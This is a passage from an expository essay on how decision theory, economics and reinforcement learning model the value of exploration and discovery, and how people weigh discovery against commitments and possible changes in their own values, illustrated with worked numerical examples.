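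In his model, a person does not know exactly how well her present situation suits her. It is worth μ₀ on average, and the alternative is worth a lower average amount, μ₁. If she explores, she pays a cost and learns the true value of both. He calls the gain from learning about the alternative switching value, and the gain from learning about the present situation catalytic value. To calculate the catalytic value, he fixes the alternative at its average, so that she learns only about what she already has:

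catalytic value = E[max(true value of present situation, μ₁)] − μ₀,

where E stands for the expected value.

For example, a woman's job is equally likely to be worth 8 or 2 to her, so its expected value is 5. A job at another firm is certainly worth 4. Without exploring, she stays and expects 5. If visiting the other firm makes her realise what her own job is worth, she will stay when it is worth 8 and leave when it is worth 2. She then expects 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 6, so the visit has a catalytic value of 1. It has no switching value in He's sense, because she already knew what the other job was worth.

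He presents this as a reason to explore even when switching is very unlikely, but the visit is worth 1 only because she would leave if she found that her own job was worth 2. If she were going to stay whatever she learned, the visit would be worth nothing, as Good's theorem implies.

The formula He derives for values that follow a bell curve behaves the same way. If the alternative is worth 1 less than the average value of the present situation, and the standard deviation of the present situation's value is 3, the catalytic value is about 0.76 and the person would leave about 37 per cent of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.5, she would leave about 2 per cent of the time, and the catalytic value falls to about 0.004. The theorem by He on "exploration without switching" concerns increasing uncertainty about the present situation. As that uncertainty grows, the probability of switching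 approaches one half.

The distinction is still useful. A person can learn something important about her present life by looking at another, even if the other holds no surprises. Exploring may lead her to keep her commitments because she concludes that they deserve more confidence than she gave them. But he assumes that she can learn how well her life suits her only by comparing it with another, and in many cases she could think about it or ask a friend.

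One of He's examples is a person in a committed relationship who dates other people to find out how much the relationship is worth. This may give a clear answer, but the relationship, like Costello's match, may not survive the test.

Some people would like to be more certain about their lives even though nothing they could learn would change what they do. A contented priest may want to know what marriage would have been like but have no thought of leaving the Church. This knowledge has no information value for him, so a model of his wish has to count the knowledge itself as something he wants.

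## Models in which discovery is valued for itself

Economists have represented wishes like the contented priest's by assigning a utility to unknown outcomes, or to closing a gap in someone's knowledge. Computer scientists have rewarded learning programs for encountering something new. Both approaches require a hard-to-justify number for how much a discovery is worth compared with everything else.

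### Consequences nobody can describe yet

In *Awareness of unawareness*, Karni and Vierø (2017) set out a theory of choice for a person who suspects that her actions may have consequences she cannot yet describe. They mention the discovery of HIV as an example. No doctor in 1950 could have listed it as a possible outcome, but a thoughtful one might have expected medicine to produce surprises.

Karni and Vierø's main example concerns two medicines for the same complaint. Doctors have used one for years. The other did better in tests but is new, and it may have long-term side effects that nobody has thought of. Each medicine can succeed or fail, and the model includes a third consequence, x, which means "none of the above" and may stand for one unknown consequence, many, or none.

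A state of the world specifies what each of the two medicines would do. If success and failure were the only possible outcomes, there would be 2² = 4 states. Adding x, an outcome the patient can't describe, raises the number to 3² = 9. In the five added states, at least one medicine results in x, so she can't fully describe them.

Karni and Vierø infer a person's values from her choices, so they allow only bets that someone could pay out. A bookmaker could not keep a promise to give the patient x, the undescribed result, if both medicines succeed, because nothing new would have turned up. But he could keep a promise to deliver whatever turns up, if something does. A bet can therefore offer x only in the five states that include an undescribed result, and no option gives the patient x for certain.

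### What the axioms require

The patient ranks lotteries over these bets, and her ranking must satisfy seven axioms. Three are standard in expected utility theory. First, she must rank the options consistently, without cycles. Second, her ranking must be continuous, which means that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she must also prefer a gamble between A and C over B when the chance of C is small enough. This rules out consequences so bad that no chance of them, however small, is acceptable. Third, if she prefers A to B, she must prefer a gamble with a half chance of A to an otherwise identical gamble with a half chance of B.

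The next three are less demanding. She cares about the chance of each consequence in each state, but not about how a lottery produces those chances. Her tastes are the same in every state. She prefers at least one option to another.

The last axiom, separability, matters most for x. It requires that her ranking of the prizes she would receive if something undescribed happened does not depend on what the bet pays in the states she can describe. Without it, the unknown could have a different utility in every bet.

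Karni and Vierø prove that a person who satisfies the axioms behaves as if she had a probability for every state, a utility for every known consequence, and one further number, u(x), for the utility of the unknown. The value of an action a is

Σ P(a leads to c) × u(c) + P(a leads to x) × u(x),

where the sum covers the known consequences c.

Suppose success is worth 10 to the patient and failure 0. She thinks the old medicine works 60 per cent of the time and otherwise fails, so its value is 6. She thinks the new one has a 70 per cent chance of success, a 20 per cent chance of failure and a 10 per cent chance of doing something nobody has described, which she values at u(x). The new medicine is therefore worth 7 + 0.1 × u(x), and she should take it if u(x) is above −10. A patient who fears the unknown and has a u(x) of −20 values the new medicine at 5 and keeps to the old one, while a patient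 who finds the unknown thrilling and has a u(x) of 15 values it at 8.5.

Karni and Vierø interpret a high u(x) as excitement or optimism and a low one as fear or pessimism. These descriptions are comparative, since a utility scale has no natural zero. Karni and Vierø place no limits on u(x), so a patient can give the unknown a utility of 4, between the utilities of success and failure. In an earlier model by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, by contrast, every surprise is either better than the best known outcome or worse than the worst.

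### Choices that would reveal the utility of the unknown

An observer can find a person's u(x) by offering her two bets that have the same outcome unless something undescribed happens. If it does, the first bet gives her whatever has turned up, and the second gives her success with probability α and failure otherwise. If she is indifferent between the bets when α is 0.4, her u(x) is 0.4 × 10 = 4.

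If she likes the unknown better than success, the observer looks for a mixture of the unknown and failure that she finds exactly as good as success. If that mixture is an even chance of each, her u(x) is 20. If she dreads the unknown more than failure, he looks for a mixture of the unknown and success that she finds exactly as good as failure. The fearful patient would be indifferent between certain failure and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of success and a one-third chance of the unknown, which gives a u(x) of −20.

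The observer also needs to know how likely she thinks a surprise is, because a 10 per cent chance of something worth −20 lowers a medicine's value by 2, as does a 20 per cent chance of something worth −10. He can tell these cases apart by asking her to bet, for ordinary prizes, on whether anything not already described will happen.

Karni and Vierø also describe a pattern of choices that would show that someone has undescribed consequences in mind. A patient bets that the new medicine is more likely to succeed than the old one, but then takes the old one. These choices would conflict if she were considering only success and failure, but they make sense if she fears an unknown side effect.

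The observer cannot tell from these choices whether she values discovery for itself. Suppose one explorer sails for an unmapped coast because he expects to find gold, while another expects misery and wants to see the coast anyway. They could have the same u(x), although it represents discovery value only for the second explorer. Any bet that yields x provides both the unknown thing and the experience of finding it, so the observer cannot measure the value of each separately.

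The theory also doesn't specify where u(x) comes from or how experience should change it. Karni and Vierø say much more about how probabilities change. If the new medicine unexpectedly causes vivid dreams, the patient has a new consequence to consider, but the ratio between her probabilities of success and failure must stay at 7 to 2. She might end up with 63 per cent for success, 18 per cent for failure, 9 per cent for vivid dreams and 10 per cent for further surprises. The probability of further surprises could also fall, as when explorers found a new region of the Earth and had less left to find, or rise, as when the discovery of the structure of DNA raised questions that biologists had not known to ask. But the theory doesn't require a patient to value the next surprise less after a nasty one.

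Paul's cases only partly fit the theory. Someone considering parenthood can name the outcome but, on Paul's view, cannot assess it. A modeller could still use x for whatever she cannot foresee about being a parent, and derive its utility from her choices. That would not help her choose, because she wanted to know the utility before choosing.

### Curiosity as a gap in knowledge

The unknown is an outcome in Karni and Vierø's theory, but it is the answer to a question in Golman and Loewenstein's *Curiosity, Information Gaps, and the Utility of Knowledge* (2014). Golman and Loewenstein argue that people care about what they know and what they think about, as well as about material outcomes. An information gap is a question that someone is aware of but cannot answer with certainty, and curiosity is the wish to close it.

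In their model, each question a person is aware of has an attention weight w, which represents how much she is thinking about it. The weight grows with the question's importance, with how strongly her surroundings bring it to mind, and with how surprising any news about it is. Each possible answer has a valence v, which is how good or bad it is to believe. Uncertainty is unpleasant in itself, and they measure it by entropy,

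H = −Σ P(answer) × log P(answer).

Entropy is 0 when she is sure of the answer and, with logarithms to base 2, 1 when two answers are equally likely. Her utility is the expected value of her material outcomes plus, for each question,

w × [Σ P(answer) × v(answer) − H].

Someone whose parent had Huntington's disease, an inherited and incurable brain disorder, has a 50% chance of carrying the gene for it. Suppose the question of whether she carries it has an attention weight of 2, the answer "no" has a valence of 0, and the answer "yes" has a valence of −6. A genetic test would affect her utility in three ways.

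The test would remove one unit of entropy from a question with a weight of 2, so her curiosity is worth 2, however bad the gene is. The average valence of her belief is −3 before the test, and the average over the two possible results is also −3, so the valences cancel out.

However, the result would also make her think about the gene more. If her attention rises from 2 to 3, she has an even chance of giving one extra unit of attention to a belief worth −6, which lowers her expected utility by 3. Golman and Loewenstein call this effect motivated attention. It explains why people look for news they expect to be good and avoid news they expect to be bad. A lecturer who expects praise opens her student evaluations right away, while one who expects complaints may hide them, even though both may be equally curious.

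The third effect is usefulness. If knowing the result would help her plan her career and family, and that help is worth 4, the test is worth 2 − 3 + 4 = 3 and she should take it. If she had no use for the result, the test would be worth −1 and she would rather not know.

Curiosity in this model is very close to discovery value, because satisfying it is worth the same whether the answer proves good or bad. But Golman and Loewenstein treat that satisfaction mainly as relief from unpleasant uncertainty. A traveller who could stop thinking about durian would no longer feel the information gap, and so would lose her reason to taste the fruit. The model therefore fits a passing urge better than a lifelong wish to see the Arctic.

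Golman and Loewenstein partly address this by suggesting that being aware of a worthwhile question has value of its own. A birdwatcher would rather notice a new songbird and learn its name than never have known it existed. If curiosity only relieved discomfort, she would gain nothing overall, since noticing the bird would open a gap in her knowledge and learning the name would close it. Golman and Loewenstein propose adding a separate term to the utility function for the questions a person is aware of, but they do not say how large it should be.

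The model also requires a list of possible answers. "Will I like durian?" has at least two, but someone who has never tasted the fruit can't list the answers to "What does durian taste like?" Karni and Vierø's theory can represent an answer that is missing from the list, and Golman and Loewenstein's can represent the desire to know an answer, but neither theory can represent both.

### Rewarding a program for curiosity

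Computer scientists had a more practical reason to model curiosity. A reinforcement learning agent makes no progress at a task if it never comes across a reward. Programmers therefore often give it a second reward for exploring:

total reward = task reward + β × bonus.

The bonus measures either novelty, such as how rarely the agent has visited a place, or prediction error, which is how badly the agent predicted its next observation. Both usually shrink as a place becomes familiar. The coefficient β sets how much task reward the agent will give up for one unit of bonus.

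In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents in 54 simulated environments with prediction error as their only reward. In one version, the agents scored more points than a randomly acting program in 75 per cent of the Atari video games, although they were not trained on points. A curious agent also got through several levels of *Super Mario Bros.* Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity worked because game designers place new things where they want players to go. In a few games, where the new things and the points were in different places, curious agents did worse than random ones.

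They also gave agents a maze of nine rooms with a single reward in the room furthest from the start. Agents that received only the task reward never found it, while those that also received the curiosity bonus usually learned to reach it every time.

For these agents, dying in a game was just another event, to be avoided "only if it is boring". In practice they did avoid it, because death returned them to the start of the game, which they could already predict. An agent rewarded this way would have no reason to avoid a death that always led somewhere new.

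### The noisy television

Prediction error is a poor measure of discovery when the next observation is random. A television showing white noise produces a different pattern every moment, and an agent can watch it for ever without getting better at predicting the next one, so its bonus for prediction error never shrinks. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) points out that a tossed coin would attract the agent in the same way.

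Burda and colleagues tested this thought experiment by putting a television in their maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents reached the goal consistently after much longer training. One of the two versions they tested ignored most features of the world that the agent could not affect, which should have protected it from ordinary noise. This did not protect it from the television, because the agent caused that noise by changing the channel.

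The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had noticed the difficulty in 1991 and proposed rewarding an agent for improving its predictions instead of for making errors. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) proposes estimating how much of an error comes from chance, and *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) presents another way to separate noise from novelty. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still calls robust exploration in noisy environments an open problem and, like Schmidhuber, proposes rewarding progress in learning.

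Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, compared several bonuses in a simulated grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each cell in one half showed the same picture of 200 black or white pixels on every visit, while each cell in the other half showed a new random picture every time. The agents moved around for 35,000 steps while a neural network learned to predict the picture in each cell. Bhaskara and Wang then measured the network's average error on the learnable half, and repeated the experiment five times.

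| What earned the bonus | Final error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Visiting cells rarely seen before | 5.59 |
| Reduction in error after one update | 2.94 |
| No bonus, random movement | 2.35 |
| Error above a learned estimate of the unavoidable error | 1.86 |
| Error above the true unavoidable error | 1.74 |

A network that guessed halfway between black and white for every pixel would have an error of about 7.07. The agent that sought prediction error therefore taught its network nothing useful about the learnable half, because it spent nearly all its time among the random pictures. Even Schmidhuber's remedy, in the simple form tested here, did worse on average than moving at random.

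Bhaskara and Wang's own method adds a second network, which estimates how much error will remain in each cell after the first has learned all it can. The agent earns a bonus only for error above that estimate. In the last 5,000 steps it spent 71 per cent of its time in the learnable half, compared with 43 per cent for the agent that moved at random. The last row of the table is for an agent given the correct estimate from the start, so it shows how much better the result could have been with a perfect second network. These results come from a very simple world with no obstacles, where random movement is unusually effective. Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tested the method in more complex environments.

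People can make a similar mistake. Someone who scrolls through random video clips all evening sees something new every few seconds but may discover very little. Kauppinen's example of Mary seeing a slightly different shade of red every day raises the same doubt about novelty. A bonus for learning is a better model of discovery value, since it runs out when there is nothing left to learn. But it is still incomplete, because it also rewards learning things that are not worth knowing, such as the 450 arbitrary patterns in the learnable half of the grid.

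### Information gain and preferences together

Active inference, a theory of behaviour developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, includes curiosity in its basic rule for choosing actions. *Geometric Methods for Sampling, Optimisation, Inference and Adaptive Agents* (Barp, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) describes the theory as treating perception, planning and learning as forms of inference. At the time, researchers had applied it less to large problems than they had reinforcement learning, though it did at least as well in simple simulated environments.

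In the usual version, an agent prefers the plan with the highest value of

expected information gain + expected log P(observation).

P represents the agent's preferences rather than its predictions, so the observations it most wants to make have the highest probability. Information gain is how far an observation would shift the agent's beliefs about the hidden state of the world. A noisy television offers little information gain to an agent that already knows the screen is random. *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise* (2024) uses a bonus based on information gain for this reason.

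Although the formula has no coefficient β, the modeller still decides how much curiosity counts when writing down the preferences. Suppose a traveller's usual breakfast is always pleasant, while an unfamiliar one is equally likely to be pleasant or nasty. Tasting it would tell her which, an information gain of log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. If her preferences make a pleasant breakfast three times as probable as a nasty one, the risk reduces the unfamiliar breakfast's value by ½ × log 3, or about 0.55. This is less than the information gain, so she should try it. If they make it nine times as probable, the reduction is about 1.10 and she should not. The decision changes at a ratio of four to one, and the theory does not determine what the ratio should be.

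In 2011 the computer scientist Laurent Orseau went further and described agents whose only goal is knowledge of their environment. His first versions suited environments without randomness, because they would also have sought out noise. In 2013 he, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter proposed an agent that seeks information gain, so it has no reason to keep tossing a coin it knows to be fair.

Orseau's agents value only discovery. Such an agent would not give up any knowledge for pleasure or to keep a promise, and its only reason to stay alive would be that it could learn nothing more after it was destroyed. In active inference, by contrast, an agent's curiosity fades as it learns about its surroundings, and its other preferences then determine what it does. Most people are more like the active inference agent, though someone with a strong enough wish to know can resemble Orseau's agents for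 a while.

### How much a discovery would have to be worth

The conflict with present commitments is easiest to see in a single choice. On the last morning of her trip, when trying something new has no information value, a traveller can have her usual breakfast, which is worth 5, or an unfamiliar dish with an expected value of 3. Let d be what she would pay, on the same scale, to find out what it is like. She should order it if

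3 + d > 5,

so d has to be above 2.

Now suppose that she is a strict vegetarian, and that there is a 10 per cent chance that the dish contains pork. Eating pork would be a breach of her commitment that she counts as a loss of 30. The expected loss is 0.1 × 30 = 3, and she should order the dish only if

3 + d − 3 > 5,

so d now has to be above 5. A traveller whose curiosity is worth 4 should try the dish if it is certainly free of meat, but not if it carries this risk.

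| Chance of a breach worth −30 | Discovery value needed |
|---|---|
| None | more than 2 |
| 1 per cent | more than 2.3 |
| 5 per cent | more than 3.5 |
| 10 per cent | more than 5 |
| 50 per cent | more than 17 |
| Certain | more than 32 |

The traveller whose curiosity is worth 4 should accept a risk of up to about 6.7 per cent. The figures also assume that she can add the value of the discovery to the other values. If a breach would spoil the experience for her, so that she no longer cared what the dish had been like, the discovery would have to be worth more to justify the same risk.

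### What could justify the number

A programmer can justify a value of β by showing that agents with it find the reward in a maze and agents without it do not. In their tests on Atari games, Burda and colleagues weighted the task reward at 1 and curiosity at 0.01, and left the best combination for later research. But justifying β by its results treats the curiosity bonus as a means to the task reward. That doesn't support a person who values discovery for itself, because she has no separate task by which to judge whether she explored enough.

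She could instead infer the number from her own choices. If she gives up a breakfast worth 5 for an unfamiliar one worth 3, but not for one worth 2, her discovery value is between 2 and 3. From this she learns how curious she was that morning, but not whether she was right to be so curious, or how much she should give up to find out what it is like to be a parent.

Golman and Loewenstein's theory gives a reason to distrust such measurements, which will often be too high if taken when curiosity is greatest. Curiosity grows with attention, so a poster of a durian above the breakfast table would increase curiosity about the fruit without making the knowledge more worthwhile. They also note that the pleasure of an answer is often small compared with the urge to get it, as when people are desperate for gossip that they forget within days. In their model, this happens because an answered question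 soon loses its importance and the surprise wears off.

A better test is whether she still wants to know once the reminders stop, and whether she has been glad of similar discoveries, including unpleasant ones. She should also check that there is something to learn, since a wish for endless novelty has the same fault as the agent in front of the television. These tests can lower an inflated number or make her more confident in a stable one, but they cannot produce a number that everyone ought to share. They measure only what the discovery is worth to her, not how much someone else's loss from the breach should count.

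### Limits and costs

The calculation treats breaking a commitment as a penalty, so a large enough discovery value can always outweigh it. In the last row of the table, a vegetarian whose curiosity has a value of 33 should eat a dish she knows contains pork. Many vegetarians would say that their commitment is instead a limit that rules out some options before they weigh the rest.

An absolute limit is hard to live by if it forbids even a small risk of a breach. Any kitchen can make a mistake, so a vegetarian who refused every chance of eating meat could never eat in a restaurant. Karni and Vierø's continuity axiom excludes such a limit, because it requires her to accept a sufficiently small risk for the sake of something better. In active inference, a modeller could impose the limit by giving the forbidden observation a preferred probability of zero. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity,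 every plan with any chance of a breach would be infinitely bad, and the agent would rate a careful kitchen as no better than a careless one.

If she limits her risk of eating meat, the limit has to cover the whole trip. If she refused only dishes with a risk above 1 per cent, she could still eat a hundred dishes at 1 per cent each, which would give her about a 63 per cent chance of eating meat at least once. With a limit for the whole trip, she has to decide which discoveries to use it on.

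A cap on risk keeps her from ordering the dish however curious she becomes, whereas a penalty can be outweighed by the value of the discovery. With a penalty of 30 for a breach, a 10 per cent risk becomes acceptable as soon as the discovery is worth more than 5. To keep her from ordering, the penalty would have to be at least 80 if the discovery were worth 10, and at least 180 if it were worth 20. A cap is therefore useful if she expects her curiosity to be strongest when her judgement is worst.

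Discovery also creates a difficulty that most other benefits do not, because breaking a commitment may itself be a new experience. A lifelong vegetarian has never tasted pork, so a bonus for unfamiliar experiences would reward her for eating it, which her commitment forbids. A person who became a traditional vampire would likewise discover a great deal in her first killing. A larger penalty for the breach can offset this reward, but it is simpler to leave the reward out. The vegetarian can still be curious about the spices while giving no weight to finding out what pork is like.

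Limits suit some commitments better than others. A man can treat his promise to nurse his father as a limit, and giving up his own routines and comforts as a loss to be weighed. An ideal such as vegetarianism may need to be treated both ways. The traveller can rule out ordering meat on purpose, whatever she would learn from it, and still accept a small risk of eating it by accident, counting each accident as a loss of 30.

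Even a strict limit doesn't settle a choice when every option breaks it. If the man has also promised his daughter that he will move abroad to help her, he will break a promise whether he goes or stays. He then has to compare the two breaches, and in that comparison his wish to know what living abroad is like may be decisive.

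## Models of choice when one's values may change

The vegetarian deciding what to order can use one set of values throughout, because eating a plate of pork will probably not change them, but someone deciding whether to become a parent may care about different things afterwards. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has extended expected utility theory to such choices. In his account, a person first treats her future utilities as facts she is unsure about, then combines them with her present ones. Other theorists have asked how a rational person may expect her values to change, and whether she should examine them before she acts.

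### Treating one's own utilities as unknown

Pettigrew explains the first step in a blog post, *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I*, using the example of a room where a visitor will either receive £5 or lose £5. She does not know how much going in will be worth to her, but she can calculate its expected utility from the two possible outcomes. If they are equally likely and every pound matters equally to her, the expected utility of going in is 0, the same as staying out.

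Vegemite is harder. It may turn out to taste like something she has eaten before, and she could include that possibility in a list. But it may also be unlike anything she knows, so she cannot list all the tastes it might have. Pettigrew suggests that she list utilities instead:

value of eating = Σ u × P(my utility for eating is u).

In his example, her utility for eating Vegemite could be −100, −50, 10, 20 or 30. With no evidence either way, she might give each a credence of one fifth. Her expected utility from eating it is then −18, so if not eating it is worth 0, she should not eat it.

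Equal credences may seem arbitrary here, since one possible taste might correspond to −100 and fifteen to −50. Pettigrew replies that this problem is not unique to unknown experiences. Someone who knows only that a handkerchief is red or blue may give red a credence of one half, but would have given it one third if she had counted light blue and dark blue separately.

This old problem can change the decision. If she had left −100 off the list, the average of the other four utilities would be 2.5, and she should eat the Vegemite. This hardly matters with something she can spit out, but a decision about parenthood should not depend on which possibilities she happened to list, so she needs evidence about how likely each utility is.

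### Learning from other people's reports

Pettigrew thinks a person considering a new experience usually has some evidence about how good it would be for her. Before she tries Vegemite, for example, friends have told her what they think of it, and she has seen their faces as they bit into it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more extreme case by Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa, in which everyone who looks inside a mysterious box has a good experience but cannot describe it. Their reports could make it rational for a person to look inside, even if she had no idea what she would see.

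L. A. Paul questions how far parents' reports about parenthood can be trusted, because parents are under pressure to say they are glad they had children, whether they are or not. Pettigrew answers that a person can allow for this pressure when she updates her credences. Suppose she thinks a friend is equally likely to be glad or sorry that he became a father. She believes that all glad fathers say they are glad, and that 60 per cent of sorry fathers say the same. If her friend says he is glad, her credence that he is should rise from 0.5 to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.3), or about 0.63. If she believed that sorry fathers always admitted it, her credence would rise to 1. The method works if she has a reasonable estimate of how often people hide their regret, which is hard to get when they have a strong motive to hide it.

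A person making such a choice also has to decide whose experience is relevant to her, a problem Sarah Moss illustrated with childbirth. If 80 per cent of parents who had always wanted children are glad they had them, compared with 40 per cent of those who had doubts, a woman who cannot tell which group she resembles more might put her own chance of being glad at 60 per cent. The more unusual her circumstances, the more widely she should spread her credences over the possible utilities.

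Paul also has an objection that better surveys would not resolve. She thinks an authentic choice requires the person to assign the values herself, and she similarly thinks Sally gives up her autonomy by following research on happiness. Bykvist replies that Sally is using evidence to get what she wants. That reply applies here too, because in Pettigrew's model a woman uses other people's ratings only to predict her own.

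### Weighing the present self against a later one

Even someone who could predict her later utilities perfectly would have to decide how much weight to give them. Pettigrew, who had no children when he wrote the post, imagined that he valued his friends' company more than a child's but would reverse this ranking if he became a parent. Orthodox decision theory uses only the ranking he holds when he chooses. He thought ignoring the later ranking would be irrational, since his later self will live with the result.

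His second step, as Randell (2023) describes it in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, is to give each of a person's past, present and possible future selves a weight, multiply each self's utilities by that weight, and add up the results. The person then chooses the option with the highest total.

A simplified example, with invented numbers and only two selves, shows what this involves. Staying as she is would be worth 8 to a woman's present self and 8 to her later self. Changing would be worth 2 to her present self and 9 to her later one. If the present self has weight w and the later self has the rest, 1 − w, then

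staying = 8w + 8(1 − w) = 8

changing = 2w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 7w.

Changing is better only if w, the present self's weight, is below 1/7. The later self gains 1 from the change, while the present self counts it as a loss of 6, so the later self needs more than six times the present self's weight.

Now suppose the present self also values finding out what the new life is like, and that this discovery is worth 3. Changing is then worth 5 to her present self, and the total becomes 9 − 4w, which is better than staying if w is below 1/4. Discovery therefore makes the change acceptable for a wider range of weights, but the later self must still count more than three times as much as the present self. If the two selves counted equally, discovery would have to be worth more than 5 for changing to be better. If only the present self counted, as in the orthodox theory, it would have to be worth more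 than 6.

In these figures, only the present self values discovery. If the later self also valued having found out, at an extra 3, changing would be worth 12 to her and would be the better choice whenever w was below 4/7. But her original rating of 9 may already include being glad that she found out, in which case adding 3 would count the same benefit twice.

The example also assumes that she knows what her later self will think. Suppose instead that 80 per cent of people like her come to value the new life at 9 and the other 20 per cent at 3, while all of them would assign a value of 8 to staying. Her later self's expected utility for changing is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.8. Changing is then worse than staying for both selves, even if discovery adds 3 to its value for her present self, so no weighting of the two selves would justify it.

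When the two selves disagree, the choice can depend on how they are weighted, and there is more than one natural way to set the weights. Suppose the woman is 30, has held her present values since she was 20, and expects to live to 80. If every year counts equally and only the future matters, nearly all the weight goes to her later self and she should change. If her past years count too, her present values cover ten of the sixty years and get a weight of 1/6, which is above the limit of 1/7, so she should stay. But if throughout those ten years she has placed a value of 3 on finding out, the limit rises to 1/4 and she should change.

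Philosophers disagree about which of these years should count. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sullivan argues that people should not discount the distant future or the past, and Boonin argues that past preferences matter even when the person who had them is dead. Both views are uncommon. Parfit's Russian would object to counting years at all, because forty years as a contented landlord would outweigh his youthful concern for the peasants. He could protect his ideal by giving his corrupted later self almost no weight, but he would need a reason for this beyond the sum itself.

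### Putting two selves on the same scale

Adding utilities makes sense only if they are measured in the same units. Suppose the later self's figures are doubled, so that staying is worth 16 to her and changing is worth 18. Her preferences, including which gambles she would accept, are the same as before. But the total for changing is now higher whenever w is below 1/4. Doubling her figures has the same effect on this limit as a discovery value of 3, even though the choice of scale is arbitrary.

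Pettigrew measures utilities using the method of the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It finds the gamble that a person considers exactly as good as a given outcome, like the bets that would reveal a patient's u(x). This fixes the distances between one self's utilities, but it does not establish that the later self's 10 represents as much value as the present self's 10.

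Pettigrew proposes scaling the selves' utility functions to each other, which he calls the matching intervals solution. One way would be to find a difference that matters equally to both selves. If the woman would mind a week of toothache as much after the change as before it, both selves could use that as a unit. But it is hard to know whether she would. When a parent says that a toothache is nothing compared with a sick child, it is unclear whether he minds the pain less or has found something worse to compare it with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that research on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare also suggests that such comparisons are hard to make.

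A person who rejected all such comparisons could not say that a small sacrifice now was worth a large benefit to her later self if her tastes had changed in the meantime, yet most people make rough judgements of this kind when they save for retirement. Rough judgements may be enough when one self has much more at stake than the other, but they are too imprecise to settle whether w should be just above or just below 1/7.

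Randell objects to the gambling method itself. She argues that risk is part of what makes some experiences valuable. A mountaineer may feel pride and a sense of adventure that a safe climb could not give her. Randell extends the point to a teacher who joins a school where the staff have become jaded. The teacher risks ceasing to care about her pupils, and if she keeps caring, she can be proud of it because the risk was real. Pettigrew's method would measure the value of this experience by comparing a guaranteed version of it with a gamble between a better outcome and a worse one, but guaranteeing the result would make it a different experience.

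The objection matters for discovery because some people take on a new life partly to find out how they will respond. A teacher who wants to know whether she can stay kind in a bleak school would have nothing to find out if someone could guarantee that she would. A modeller could include the risk in the description of the outcome, but then nobody could offer her that outcome for certain, just as nobody in Karni and Vierø's theory can be given an undescribed consequence for certain. Randell accepts that willingness to gamble is normally a fair guide to how much people want something, so her argument limits the method's use only for a particular group of choices, which she thinks includes many transformative ones.

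### Treating one's later self as someone else

Pettigrew's weighted sum works like a rule for combining different people's preferences into a group decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Paul's objection that a person should not treat her future self as a third party, because she is deciding about her own life and wants to see the future as hers. Paul thinks a childless woman can imagine her present self with a baby, but cannot take the point of view of the parent she would become.

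The philosopher Chan makes a related point about Pascal's wager, the argument that people should try to believe in God because believers may gain infinite happiness. If faith would change a non-believer's practical identity, she will find it hard to see the believer's happiness as a benefit to herself, so an appeal to self-interest fails however large the reward.

One reply to Paul is that a person can have good reason to consider a later self whose outlook she cannot share. A twenty-year-old may be unable to imagine what she will want at seventy, but she would be reckless to spend her whole pension for that reason. She can also give her later self more weight than she would give a stranger. Paul is still right that assigning a weight to the future life does not make it feel like her own, so Pettigrew's sum will not provide that connection to someone who wants it before she chooses.

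The comparison with a group is partly misleading because a committee's members exist whichever way they vote, whereas the woman's choice determines which later self will exist. If she stays, no later self will ever value the new life at 9. The example avoided this complication by making staying worth 8 to both selves. The philosopher Rachael Briggs has proposed counting only the preferences a person actually has during her life, excluding those of merely possible selves, without favouring her present ones. On this approach, if the woman stays and her values do not change, all her actual selves will prefer staying. If she changes, she will have one self who objected and another who approves. She still has to compare a life without disagreement with one in which her selves disagree.

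### Expecting to change one's mind

A theorist can limit how far a rational person may expect her present and later values to differ, instead of combining them. The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson proposed two principles of this kind in 2021 for people who expect awareness growth. As London and Mohseni describe the first, a person's present credence in something should equal the average of the credences she expects to have when she is aware of more. Suppose a woman is 60 per cent confident that she would make a good teacher. She may think a year in a school is equally likely to raise her confidence to 80 per cent or lower it to 40. But if she were sure it would fall to 40 per cent, her confidence should already be 40 per cent.

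Steele and Stefánsson's second principle applies the same idea to preferences. A rational person should not expect awareness growth to change her preference ranking. She can admit that it might, as long as she does not foresee the direction of the change. If she is confident that a fuller understanding would lead her to prefer teaching to banking, she should prefer teaching now.

Parenthood is a difficult test for this principle. The child-free woman in Paul's talk can foresee that having a child would reverse her ranking. If the reversal would come from learning something about parenthood, the principle gives her reason to reconsider her ranking today. She doesn't need to know what she would learn, as long as she trusts it and knows how it would change her ranking. Parfit said much the same about a young man who expects to acquire better-justified values.

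But people can also change their rankings without learning anything relevant. Someone who knows that a month of smoking would make her crave cigarettes has no reason to want one now. The Russian is in a similar position, since he expects wealth to corrupt him rather than inform him. In such cases, a foreseeable reversal is not evidence that the present ranking is mistaken.

New parents go through both kinds of change at once. By the time a mother learns what it is like to love her child, she already loves the child. Suppose nine in ten people like the child-free woman come to prefer parenthood. To apply the principle, she would need to know how much of that change came from what they learned and how much from becoming attached to their children. Parents may be unable to tell her, because either change could lead them to say they had not understood before. She can therefore keep her ranking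 without being irrational. She would have less excuse if parents described things she had never considered but could see were important, such as friendship with their grown children.

The principle is of little use to someone who cannot foresee which way her values will change. An emigrant who thinks a new country is as likely to weaken her attachment to home as to strengthen it already satisfies the principle, so she gets no further guidance from it. She may still want to find out which will happen.

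### Working out what one already values

London and Mohseni study a milder kind of change, in which a person becomes clearer about values she already has. In their main illustration, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and both claim it. At first, each thinks only of sharing it or fighting for it. When they consider what they want it for, they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. They can now share it in a way that suits both better than any option they had considered.

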